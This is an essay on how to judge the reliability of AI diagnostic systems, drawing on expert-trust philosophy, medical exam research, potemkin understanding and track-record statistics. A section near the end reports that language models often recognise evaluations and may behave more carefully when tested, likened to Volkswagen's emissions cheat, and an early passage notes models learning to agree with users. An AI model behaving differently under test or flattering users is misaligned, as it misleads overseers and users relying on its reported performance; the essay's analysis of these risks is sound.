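In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman, the philosopher behind process reliabilism, considered how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose the clinic's doctor asks a cardiologist, who blames high blood pressure, while the system's diagnosis is still amyloidosis. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

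She could start with the arguments each side gives. A novice often can't assess an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks she can sometimes see who answers the other's objections and who avoids them. He admits that a polished debater can look better than a more knowledgeable rival. This problem is much worse with a language model. A person who can answer every objection about heart disease has usually spent years learning about it, but a model can write fluently about nearly anything. If the doctor asks it to defend high blood pressure instead, it will probably make a smooth case for that too. She should give almost no weight to how well the system argues, though she can still check the facts it cites.

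The second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts. Goldman points out that the number of people who agree proves little by itself. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he says, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Different AI systems learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence, and agreement between copies of one model adds almost none. The doctor would learn more from a second cardiologist who reads the man's notes before seeing the system's answer.

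Third, a novice can ask whether other experts consider this one competent. Degrees, licences and exam results are judgements of this kind. AI systems have similar credentials, including benchmark scores and published evaluations, and these are useful if the people who award them have tested the right things. Much of the trouble with exams comes from testing the wrong things.

The fourth sign is evidence of interests and biases. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to recommend operating. An AI system earns no fee, but the company that sells it does, so the doctor should find out who paid for the system and who gains if the clinic orders more tests. The system may also have learned to agree with her if people trained it by rating its answers. Knowing the company's interests won't reveal this bias, but she can test for it by asking the same question with and without her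 opinion.

Goldman thought the fifth sign, the expert's track record, might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. This sign transfers to AI better than the other four. In one way it works better for AI than for people, because a hospital can test a system on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, but can't test a cardiologist that way.

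### When intuition deserves confidence

Experts often can't say how they know something. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to believe them anyway. Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose hunches were often excellent. Kahneman came from the tradition of Meehl, whose formulas often matched or beat clinicians' judgments. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

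Some nurses on wards for premature babies can recognise an infection before blood tests do. The babies show real signs of infection, and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers may work just as hard, but their cues have little to do with future prices. Kahneman and Klein also contrast anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions within minutes, with radiologists, who often never hear whether they read a scan correctly. They warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because people can feel equally sure with or without reliable cues and feedback.

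The first condition applies to AI unchanged, since no system can learn a pattern that isn't there. The second needs more care because, although a model has read far more case reports than any doctor, most of its early training rewarded it for predicting the next piece of text. Later training may have rewarded it for answers that graders liked or that matched an answer key. None of this is the same as learning what happened to the patient. The doctor could reasonably ask the system's makers whether they trained or tested it on cases where a biopsy later confirmed the diagnosis.

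Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, without noticing where their skill ends. But people's weaknesses tend to be ones their colleagues have learned to expect. A new doctor who handles a hard case well can almost certainly handle the easy ones, and exams for doctors rely on regularities like this.

### Do exam scores predict how patients fare?

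Medical exams help us judge doctors only if doctors who score higher also give their patients better care. The best evidence comes from the United States, where doctors must pass a three-part licensing exam, the USMLE, to practise.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the licensing exam scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. The patients were admitted between 2017 and 2019 with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or a stroke. After adjusting for differences among patients, doctors and hospitals, each one-standard-deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that the patient would die in hospital (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is between one and two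 deaths per thousand patients.

The true link may be stronger, because people who failed the exam never became doctors and so don't appear in the data. But the research took place within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the scores and has an interest in showing that they matter. It also reused the data from a 2024 paper by John Norcini and colleagues, which had found nearly the same effect, so the two results count for less than two separate studies would.

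The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post about the Norcini paper, raises the more basic problem that a patient's outcome is hard to credit to one person. A stroke patient, for example, sees emergency doctors, a neurologist, a radiologist and whoever is on call that night. The post also suggests that good scores help students get into better training programs, and that the training, rather than whatever the exam measures, may be what helps their patients.

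Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. After adjusting for the hospital each doctor worked in, they found that patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital in that time, than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference in deaths was about three per thousand patients. Within thirty days, patients of the top-quarter doctors were 3.5% less likely to die, and there was no significant difference in readmissions.

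Gray and colleagues also found that high ratings from supervisors at the end of doctors' training were not associated with improvement on any outcome, even when the ratings were for medical knowledge. The supervisors had watched the doctors work for years, so their ratings should have been excellent evidence of Goldman's third kind. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) presents this as evidence that standardised exams are better than subjective judgement. ABIM isn't neutral, since it runs the exam and employs the study's lead author, but the outcomes it cites are deaths and readmissions, which are hard to fudge.

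The ratings have some value. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, studied 1,349 doctors in their first year of practice. For those whom supervisors had rated higher for professionalism and communication, the share of patients giving the most favorable answer was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher, depending on the question. The supervisors had apparently noticed differences in how these doctors treated people that a written exam would not have measured.

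Several studies have found no link between exam scores and performance, though some are weaker evidence than others. *Pediatric residency milestone performance* (Miller, Nowalk and colleagues, 2024) found no significant correlation between one part of the licensing exam and later ratings in a children's medicine programme with 188 trainees. But Gray and colleagues found that such ratings didn't predict deaths, so the ratings may be the problem. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* (Lombardi, Chidiac and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 92 studies and found that licensing scores often predicted later exam scores but had weak or no links with many ratings of trainees' work.

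Other studies measured outcomes closer to patients, with mixed results. In *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*, Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues (2024) studied only 56 anaesthetists in Ethiopia. Each extra percentage point on the licensing exam went with 18% lower odds that a patient would have a critical incident, such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure, but scores didn't predict patient satisfaction or how many safety standards the anaesthetists met. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the literature didn't strongly support the belief that certified internists get better results. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) found that scores correlate with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but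 that nobody had shown a causal connection.

Doctors who do well on exams probably get slightly better results, and the newer American studies make this more likely than it looked in 2016. But all of these studies compare people who have already had years of professional education.

### Why the inference may fail for AI

Medical examiners don't need to test experience and skills that they can assume every doctor has, but an AI system with a top score may have none of them. Even doctors with very different scores have trained on wards under supervision, can see that a patient is turning blue, and know to ring the laboratory when a result makes no sense. Until 2021 the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) had a separate test of clinical skills. The examiners could abolish it partly because new doctors go on to practise those skills in front of senior doctors.

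High exam scores may help patients partly by getting students into better training, which wouldn't apply to an AI system. A model's training text may also have included the exam questions or close variants, and a student who had seen the questions beforehand would lose the marks.

The scores still have some value. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The models averaged 90% on medical exam questions. Across models and topics, higher exam accuracy went with fewer repeats of mistakes that practising doctors had previously confirmed in AI answers. The exams had therefore captured something relevant to patients, but it is unclear how much else one can infer from a pass.

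### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people. Nobody can test a student on every use of a concept, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will keep making the same mistake, so one well-chosen question will expose it.

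Mancoridis and colleagues put this more formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A good exam is built from keystones. But if a model can have interpretations that no human would have, it could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

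In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to complete a poem using that scheme, and when asked, it recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person doing all three.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could use it to judge whether something was an example, write an example on request, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit.

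| Share of wrong answers after a correct definition | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

Guessing would give wrong answers 50% of the time in the first column, so Mancoridis and colleagues double those figures to make 1 equivalent to chance. They report an overall rate of 0.55 on this scale. The other two columns don't need this adjustment.

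"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also tested whether the models had a strange but stable idea of each concept or no stable idea. A person with a consistent misconception would agree with their own earlier answers, so the test asked each model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't one, and later asked the same model to judge what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03. In a related test, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when asked to grade it.

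### Objections to the potemkin argument

The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people also recite definitions they can't use, as students often do when they memorise material for exams. The objection is fair because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people, so we don't know how far 40% is from an ordinary student's rate. But they do show examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, and the post also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

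Asking for a definition is also a weaker test than a real medical exam, which asks candidates to apply what they know to a described patient. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to meet this objection by passing a model only if it gave a correct definition and also judged some examples correctly. The models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on further questions, which is more worrying than the original result.

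Their conclusion also goes slightly beyond what their mathematics shows. They say exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand as people do. But such an exam would still work if it happened to catch every kind of error models make, including errors no person would make. Examiners could in principle design new exams around the errors models make. This would be hard, because examiners have had centuries to learn how students go wrong but only a few years to learn how language models do, and the models' errors may change with each release.

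Someone can also know a concept well and still make mistakes when using it, as when a person who knows how long multiplication works gets a long sum wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes out a correct procedure and then fails to follow it, and notes that having an ordinary program carry out the procedure avoids the problem. Similarly, *CORE* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o failed a mathematics exercise because of a conceptual error, it could usually still describe the concept accurately and in full. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, some potemkins may be cases of deep understanding with a weak hold. Developers could then fix the hold, but until they did, a patient could still be harmed if a doctor trusted the model because it had defined a concept correctly.

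Newer models make such elementary errors less often than those in the 2025 experiment, but they still sometimes fail to apply what they know in work that matters more. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer treatment cases, depending on the model, recent models had the relevant clinical knowledge but didn't use it to reach a definite decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but it was quicker to commit to a treatment, often the wrong one. These percentages measure something narrower than the potemkin rates, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved.

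Mancoridis and Hitzig tested consistency again with their ten newer models and 491 concepts. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether the result had it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept, but 0.60 on a test that had them list several examples. In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. Some models that had answered the original question correctly got their own version wrong.

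The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for the models' exam scores. This held only when comparing one model with another. A single model's consistency on a topic didn't predict whether it made more mistakes there. Ten models is a small number, and a model that tends to say yes to everything will approve its own work and so look consistent. Still, the result is a reason for caution about judging models by consistency, as people judge human experts. People take a colleague's giving the same answer on Monday and Friday as evidence that she knows what she is talking about, but a model can give the same wrong answer both times.

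### How people generalise from one answer to the next

Most people decide what else to ask an AI system by asking it a few things and seeing how it does, without ever seeing its exam results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this habit. They showed people whether a question had received a right or wrong answer and asked how this changed their expectations about a different question. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

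People's judgements followed patterns regular enough for a fairly simple language model to predict, but the AI systems' performance didn't fit those patterns. When mistakes were serious enough that people would use a system only where they felt sure of it, larger and more capable models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. People learn to avoid a weak model because it fails early, but when a strong model answers hard questions correctly, they come to trust it and then rely on it for seemingly related questions that it gets wrong.

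These models were from 2024 and earlier, and today's have fewer unexpected gaps in their abilities, but the mechanism could still affect the doctor. If the system has just diagnosed a rare disease that she missed, she will naturally assume that it can work out a safe dose of a common drug, as she could reasonably assume of a cardiologist.

### Good alone, much worse with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether people who consult a model benefit from its medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

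When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people who had no assigned model.

The conversations show some of what went wrong. People often left out important details, and the models didn't always ask for them. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition, but the user didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither standard exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

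The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill might say more, or might be too frightened to say much. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but we couldn't learn that from a higher exam score. Exam writers already know the diagnosis, so they include the relevant facts in the question. A large part of a doctor's job is finding out those facts from patients who don't know which ones are relevant.

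The man in the clinic would probably never have mentioned his wrists to a chatbot, since he had no reason to connect them with his breathing. The clinic's system found his wrist operations because someone had recorded them in his notes, and a doctor read its answer. The system may therefore be much more likely to help him than the results for the public suggest.

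## How much a track record can prove

Even a track record, the most useful of Goldman's five signs for judging an AI system, can prove less than it seems. Suppose the clinic's system has assessed 250 heart patients and, judging by what happened to them later, has never made a serious mistake. The doctor would be right to find this encouraging, but a system that makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200 would still have more than a 25% chance of assessing 250 patients without making one.

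### The rule of three

Statisticians can use a clean record to set an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases don't affect one another, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. A system that fails more often than that would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians conventionally treat higher failure rates as ruled out.

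The upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

A record of 250 clean cases, the size of a review that Utah set for an AI system that renews prescriptions, gives a bound of 3/250, or 1.2%. The clinic's record is therefore compatible with one serious mistake in every 83 patients. To show that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the clinic would need about 30,000 clean cases. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the clinic would then need about 47,000 cases.

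The system may be far better than the bound, but 250 cases are too few to distinguish a system that fails once in 500 cases from one that fails once in 50,000, since both would probably have a clean record. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If the clinic finds out about only half of the system's serious mistakes, because patients move away or die of something else, its 250 clean cases provide about as much evidence as 125 cases in which any serious mistake would have been noticed.

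Surgeons' records have the same limits. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 of these operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above 3%. Reaching 30,000 operations would take five a day, 200 days a year, for thirty years. So patients who trust a surgeon not to make a very rare mistake are relying on the results of other surgeons with similar training and on common knowledge about how careful people work, as well as on that surgeon's own record.

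### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

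In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running together, they would wait 114 years. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so the real times would be longer.

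Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't get around this. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But common faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less of the risk. If the same trend continued, the program's engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

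Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely software that has never failed is to keep working. Someone who knows only that the software has run for t hours without a failure should put the chance that it will run for another s hours without one at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

If a hospital used two systems that each missed one diagnosis in 1,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same diagnosis only once in a million cases. But Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't confirm that rare failures are unrelated without the enormous amount of testing they were trying to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini add that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, according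 to research cited by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. The same is true of doctors, since a second cardiologist is more likely to miss an illness that the first one missed.

People can test a diagnostic system much faster than they use it, which gives it an advantage over a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month in use, and engineers could test an input in a tenth of a second, testing it even to the airliner standard would take only 16 days. Similarly, a hospital could run 30,000 old cases through a language model fairly quickly.

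The hospital would then need the right answers to all 30,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, so other doubts now matter more, such as whether the method for marking the answers can be trusted. If one answer in 500 in the hospital's key is wrong, a perfect system will seem to fail once in 500 cases, no matter how many cases it is tested on. For heart disease, the key will often be another doctor's opinion, and it will record some cases of amyloidosis as high blood pressure.

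### A fleet with a very large record

Driverless cars are the best-known example of a system people want to judge by its record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Showing that they were 20% better would take billions of miles.

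A decade later, one company has covered about the smaller of those distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected at the rate for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less common. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

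Even this record is too short to answer Kalra and Paddock's question. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and each death raises the distance required.

Waymo's figures for individual cities show how little a small clean record proves. Its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which Waymo reports on its website as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. People who feel safe in a Waymo in Atlanta are relying mostly on its record in other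 cities, and on the assumption that Atlanta is similar.

An individual driver's record proves even less. Waymo describes its total as more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime about 900,000 miles. At the human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's cities, more than four in five average drivers would go that far without one. So someone who has driven for sixty years without a serious crash may be an excellent driver, but an average driver would probably have the same record.

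Waymo produced these figures itself, though from crash reports it must file with the US government. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied part of the period, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own estimate. For all crashes that a typical driver would report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The estimated safety benefit therefore depends partly on which crashes one counts and where.

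IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish how far their cars drive. Without distances, counts of failures can be misleading. Pan and colleagues examined how often test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars did so 224 times and its rival Zoox's cars 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so their rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. A list of an AI system's medical errors is just as hard to interpret if nobody knows how many patients it assessed.

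### What knowledge of a system's workings is worth

Few AI systems in medicine or law will soon have a record as large as Waymo's. But someone who knows how a system works may not need so many cases to judge it. Suppose a program that calculates drug doses either converts units correctly every time or has a hidden fault that makes it fail, on average, once in 1,000 cases. Suppose it then gets 1,000 cases right.

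If the program never fails, 1,000 clean cases were certain. If it has the fault, the chance of that result was 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.37. Someone who started by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5 should now put the probability that the program never fails at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or about 0.73. An engineer who had read the code and found good reason to start at 0.9 should be at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 0.96, after the same 1,000 cases. The first person would need about 2,200 more clean cases to become equally confident.

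A reliabilist can accept this way of valuing understanding, because it measures knowledge of the workings by how many fewer cases a track record needs. In a related argument, Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that good engineering practice is evidence that software contains no faults at all, not that it fails at some particular low rate. Evidence that an AI model's circuitry is sound might similarly support the claim that it makes no mistakes on a narrow task, but it couldn't justify a probability of 0.9 that a language model never makes a mistake about heart disease.

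The result is only as reliable as the starting probability. A doctor who starts at 0.9 because the system writes confidently will also end at 0.96, though she has learned nothing that justifies starting so high. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that strong initial beliefs need a scientific foundation, and thought that most claims for methods of building software lacked one. Their formula gives a six in seven chance that a team's next system will be excellent if its method has produced five excellent systems in a row and nothing else is known about the method. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that expensive analyses intended to show that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong. If even those analyses are often wrong, a starting probability of 0.9 needs a lot of support.

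The result also depends on which possibilities the calculation includes. Suppose the dose program might instead have a rarer fault that makes it fail once in 10,000 cases, and all three possibilities start with equal weight. After 1,000 clean cases, the probability that the program never fails is only about 0.44, and the probability that it has the rarer fault is about 0.40, because the clean cases are strong evidence against the more common fault but very weak evidence against the rarer one.

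People make the same kind of inference about professionals. A newly qualified surgeon has almost no record, but a hospital has watched many earlier graduates of the same training, so it starts with a well-supported opinion of this one. With a new kind of AI system, there may be no earlier systems with similar training to judge it by.

### Unusual cases

All these figures assume that the next case is like the past ones. The doctor's trouble finding past cases similar enough to the man in the clinic is an example of what philosophers call the reference-class problem. In the 1940s, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics.

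This is sensible advice, but it may not help the doctor much. Suppose the system has been right for 96% of 10,000 patients, but only 12 of them had thickened heart walls and earlier wrist surgery, and it was right for 9 of those. That is 75%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. The doctor's only precise figure comes from patients who are mostly unlike this man, and the figure for patients who resemble him is very rough.

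Engineers can often learn more from a small number of tests by making the conditions worse than those expected in use. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning usually doesn't work for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. The clinic's system might diagnose a very difficult case correctly and then get an easier one wrong because of an odd phrase in the patient's notes.

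A cardiologist may have seen no more patients like this man than the system has, but her colleagues wouldn't expect an odd phrase in the notes to confuse her.

### Changed conditions and updates

Waymo's comparison covers ordinary city streets and leaves out motorways, where the company hasn't yet driven enough miles. None of the cities gets much snow, and the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would drive in a Minnesota blizzard, and more miles in Phoenix wouldn't change that. A hospital faces the same difficulty when it buys a diagnostic system that other hospitals tested on younger patients or with a different scanner.

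A person's track record doesn't perfectly predict how well they will do in a new workplace either. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. Surgeons got better results at a hospital if they had recently done more operations there, but operations they had done elsewhere made no significant difference. A surgeon's results apparently depend partly on the team and the equipment. A surgeon who moves usually knows that the new hospital is different and can ask for help, but an AI system moved to a new setting may give no sign that anything has changed.

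Pan and colleagues write that evidence of reliability expires when the model changes, and also when someone changes the tools it uses or the documents it searches. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. Engineers have to run the software for a long time again to be confident that a fix has worked.

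Updates can have large effects on language models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Both versions had the same name, so a user could easily have thought the March results still applied. These are old models and this was one narrow task, but developers still replace their models frequently.

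Waymo combines the miles driven under all its software versions, arguing that dividing them would leave too few for each version and that recent miles make up most of the total. The combined record is reasonable for estimating the fleet's overall effect on road safety, but it is weaker evidence about a newly installed version. Waymo uses separate tests to decide whether each new version is ready.

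A clinic can keep part of the old version's track record by running old cases through the new version. If both versions give the same answers on 3,000 cases, the rule of three implies that they disagree on at most about 0.1% of similar cases, so the new version's failure rate can be at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. If the answers differ in 60 cases, someone can examine those 60 instead of starting again.

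Doctors change too, but usually more slowly. A cardiologist who takes a course on a new drug can still read a heart scan afterwards, so her colleagues needn't retest everything she does. But if a surgeon has a stroke, colleagues have good reason to look again at the surgeon's record.

### Systems that recognise a test

A record of tests is useful only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in millions of diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Even 30,000 passes in the laboratory would not have shown how much the cars polluted on the road.

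Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts published in February 2026, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which made safety testing before release less reliable.

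A test is still informative if the system recognises it but behaves as it always does. Medical students know when they are sitting an exam, and their marks still mean something. But a system may be more careful or more obedient when it detects a test, and a high score would then be evidence mainly of how it behaves in tests.

People also behave differently when someone is watching. In a 2017 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Michael Barnett and colleagues studied patients admitted to American hospitals during weeks of unannounced inspections and in the weeks before and after. Of those admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within thirty days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. The difference is small, and doctors can change their behavior only so much, because they can't acquire new skills for a week and then lose them, but nobody knows whether AI systems have similar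 limits.

The safest remedy is to collect the record from real work, as Waymo does when it counts crashes on paid rides. A clinic could let the system diagnose real patients for several months without showing its answers to their doctors, and then compare those answers with what the patients turned out to have. It would be harder for the system to distinguish these cases from ordinary use, because the only difference would be that the doctors didn't see its answers.

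## Why systems with the same accuracy can deserve different trust

Suppose the clinic tries two systems in this way on the same 1,000 patients, and each makes 50 errors. One, SIGNAL, marks 100 answers as uncertain, and these include 45 of its errors. The other, FLAT, reports 95% confidence in every answer. If a cardiologist reviews SIGNAL's 100 uncertain answers and corrects the mistakes, 5 errors remain. With FLAT she has no reason to review one answer rather than another, so checking any 100 will catch about 5 errors and leave about 45. She would have to check about 900 answers to get down to 5 errors.

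The ranking can change again once she knows what the errors are. Suppose SIGNAL's 5 remaining errors are missed heart attacks, while FLAT's 45 are false alarms that each send a healthy person for an unnecessary scan. If a missed heart attack is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, as most people would think, FLAT is the safer system, even though both systems were right about 95% of the patients.

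### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long cared about how a system fails as well as how often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and try to measure each separately from accuracy.

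A consistent agent gets the same result when it does the same task again. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and find p, the share of runs that succeed. With T tasks, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents are both 50% accurate. The first passes every task half the time, so p = 0.5 throughout and it scores 0. The second always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, so p is either 1 or 0, (2p − 1)² is 1 for every task, and it scores 1. A manager could learn which tasks the second agent passes and use it only for those, but would need to check all of the first agent's work.

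Consistency means little without accuracy, because an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Luck can also look like consistency when there are few runs. Over five runs, an agent with an even chance of passing each task would score about 0.2 on average, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by chance.

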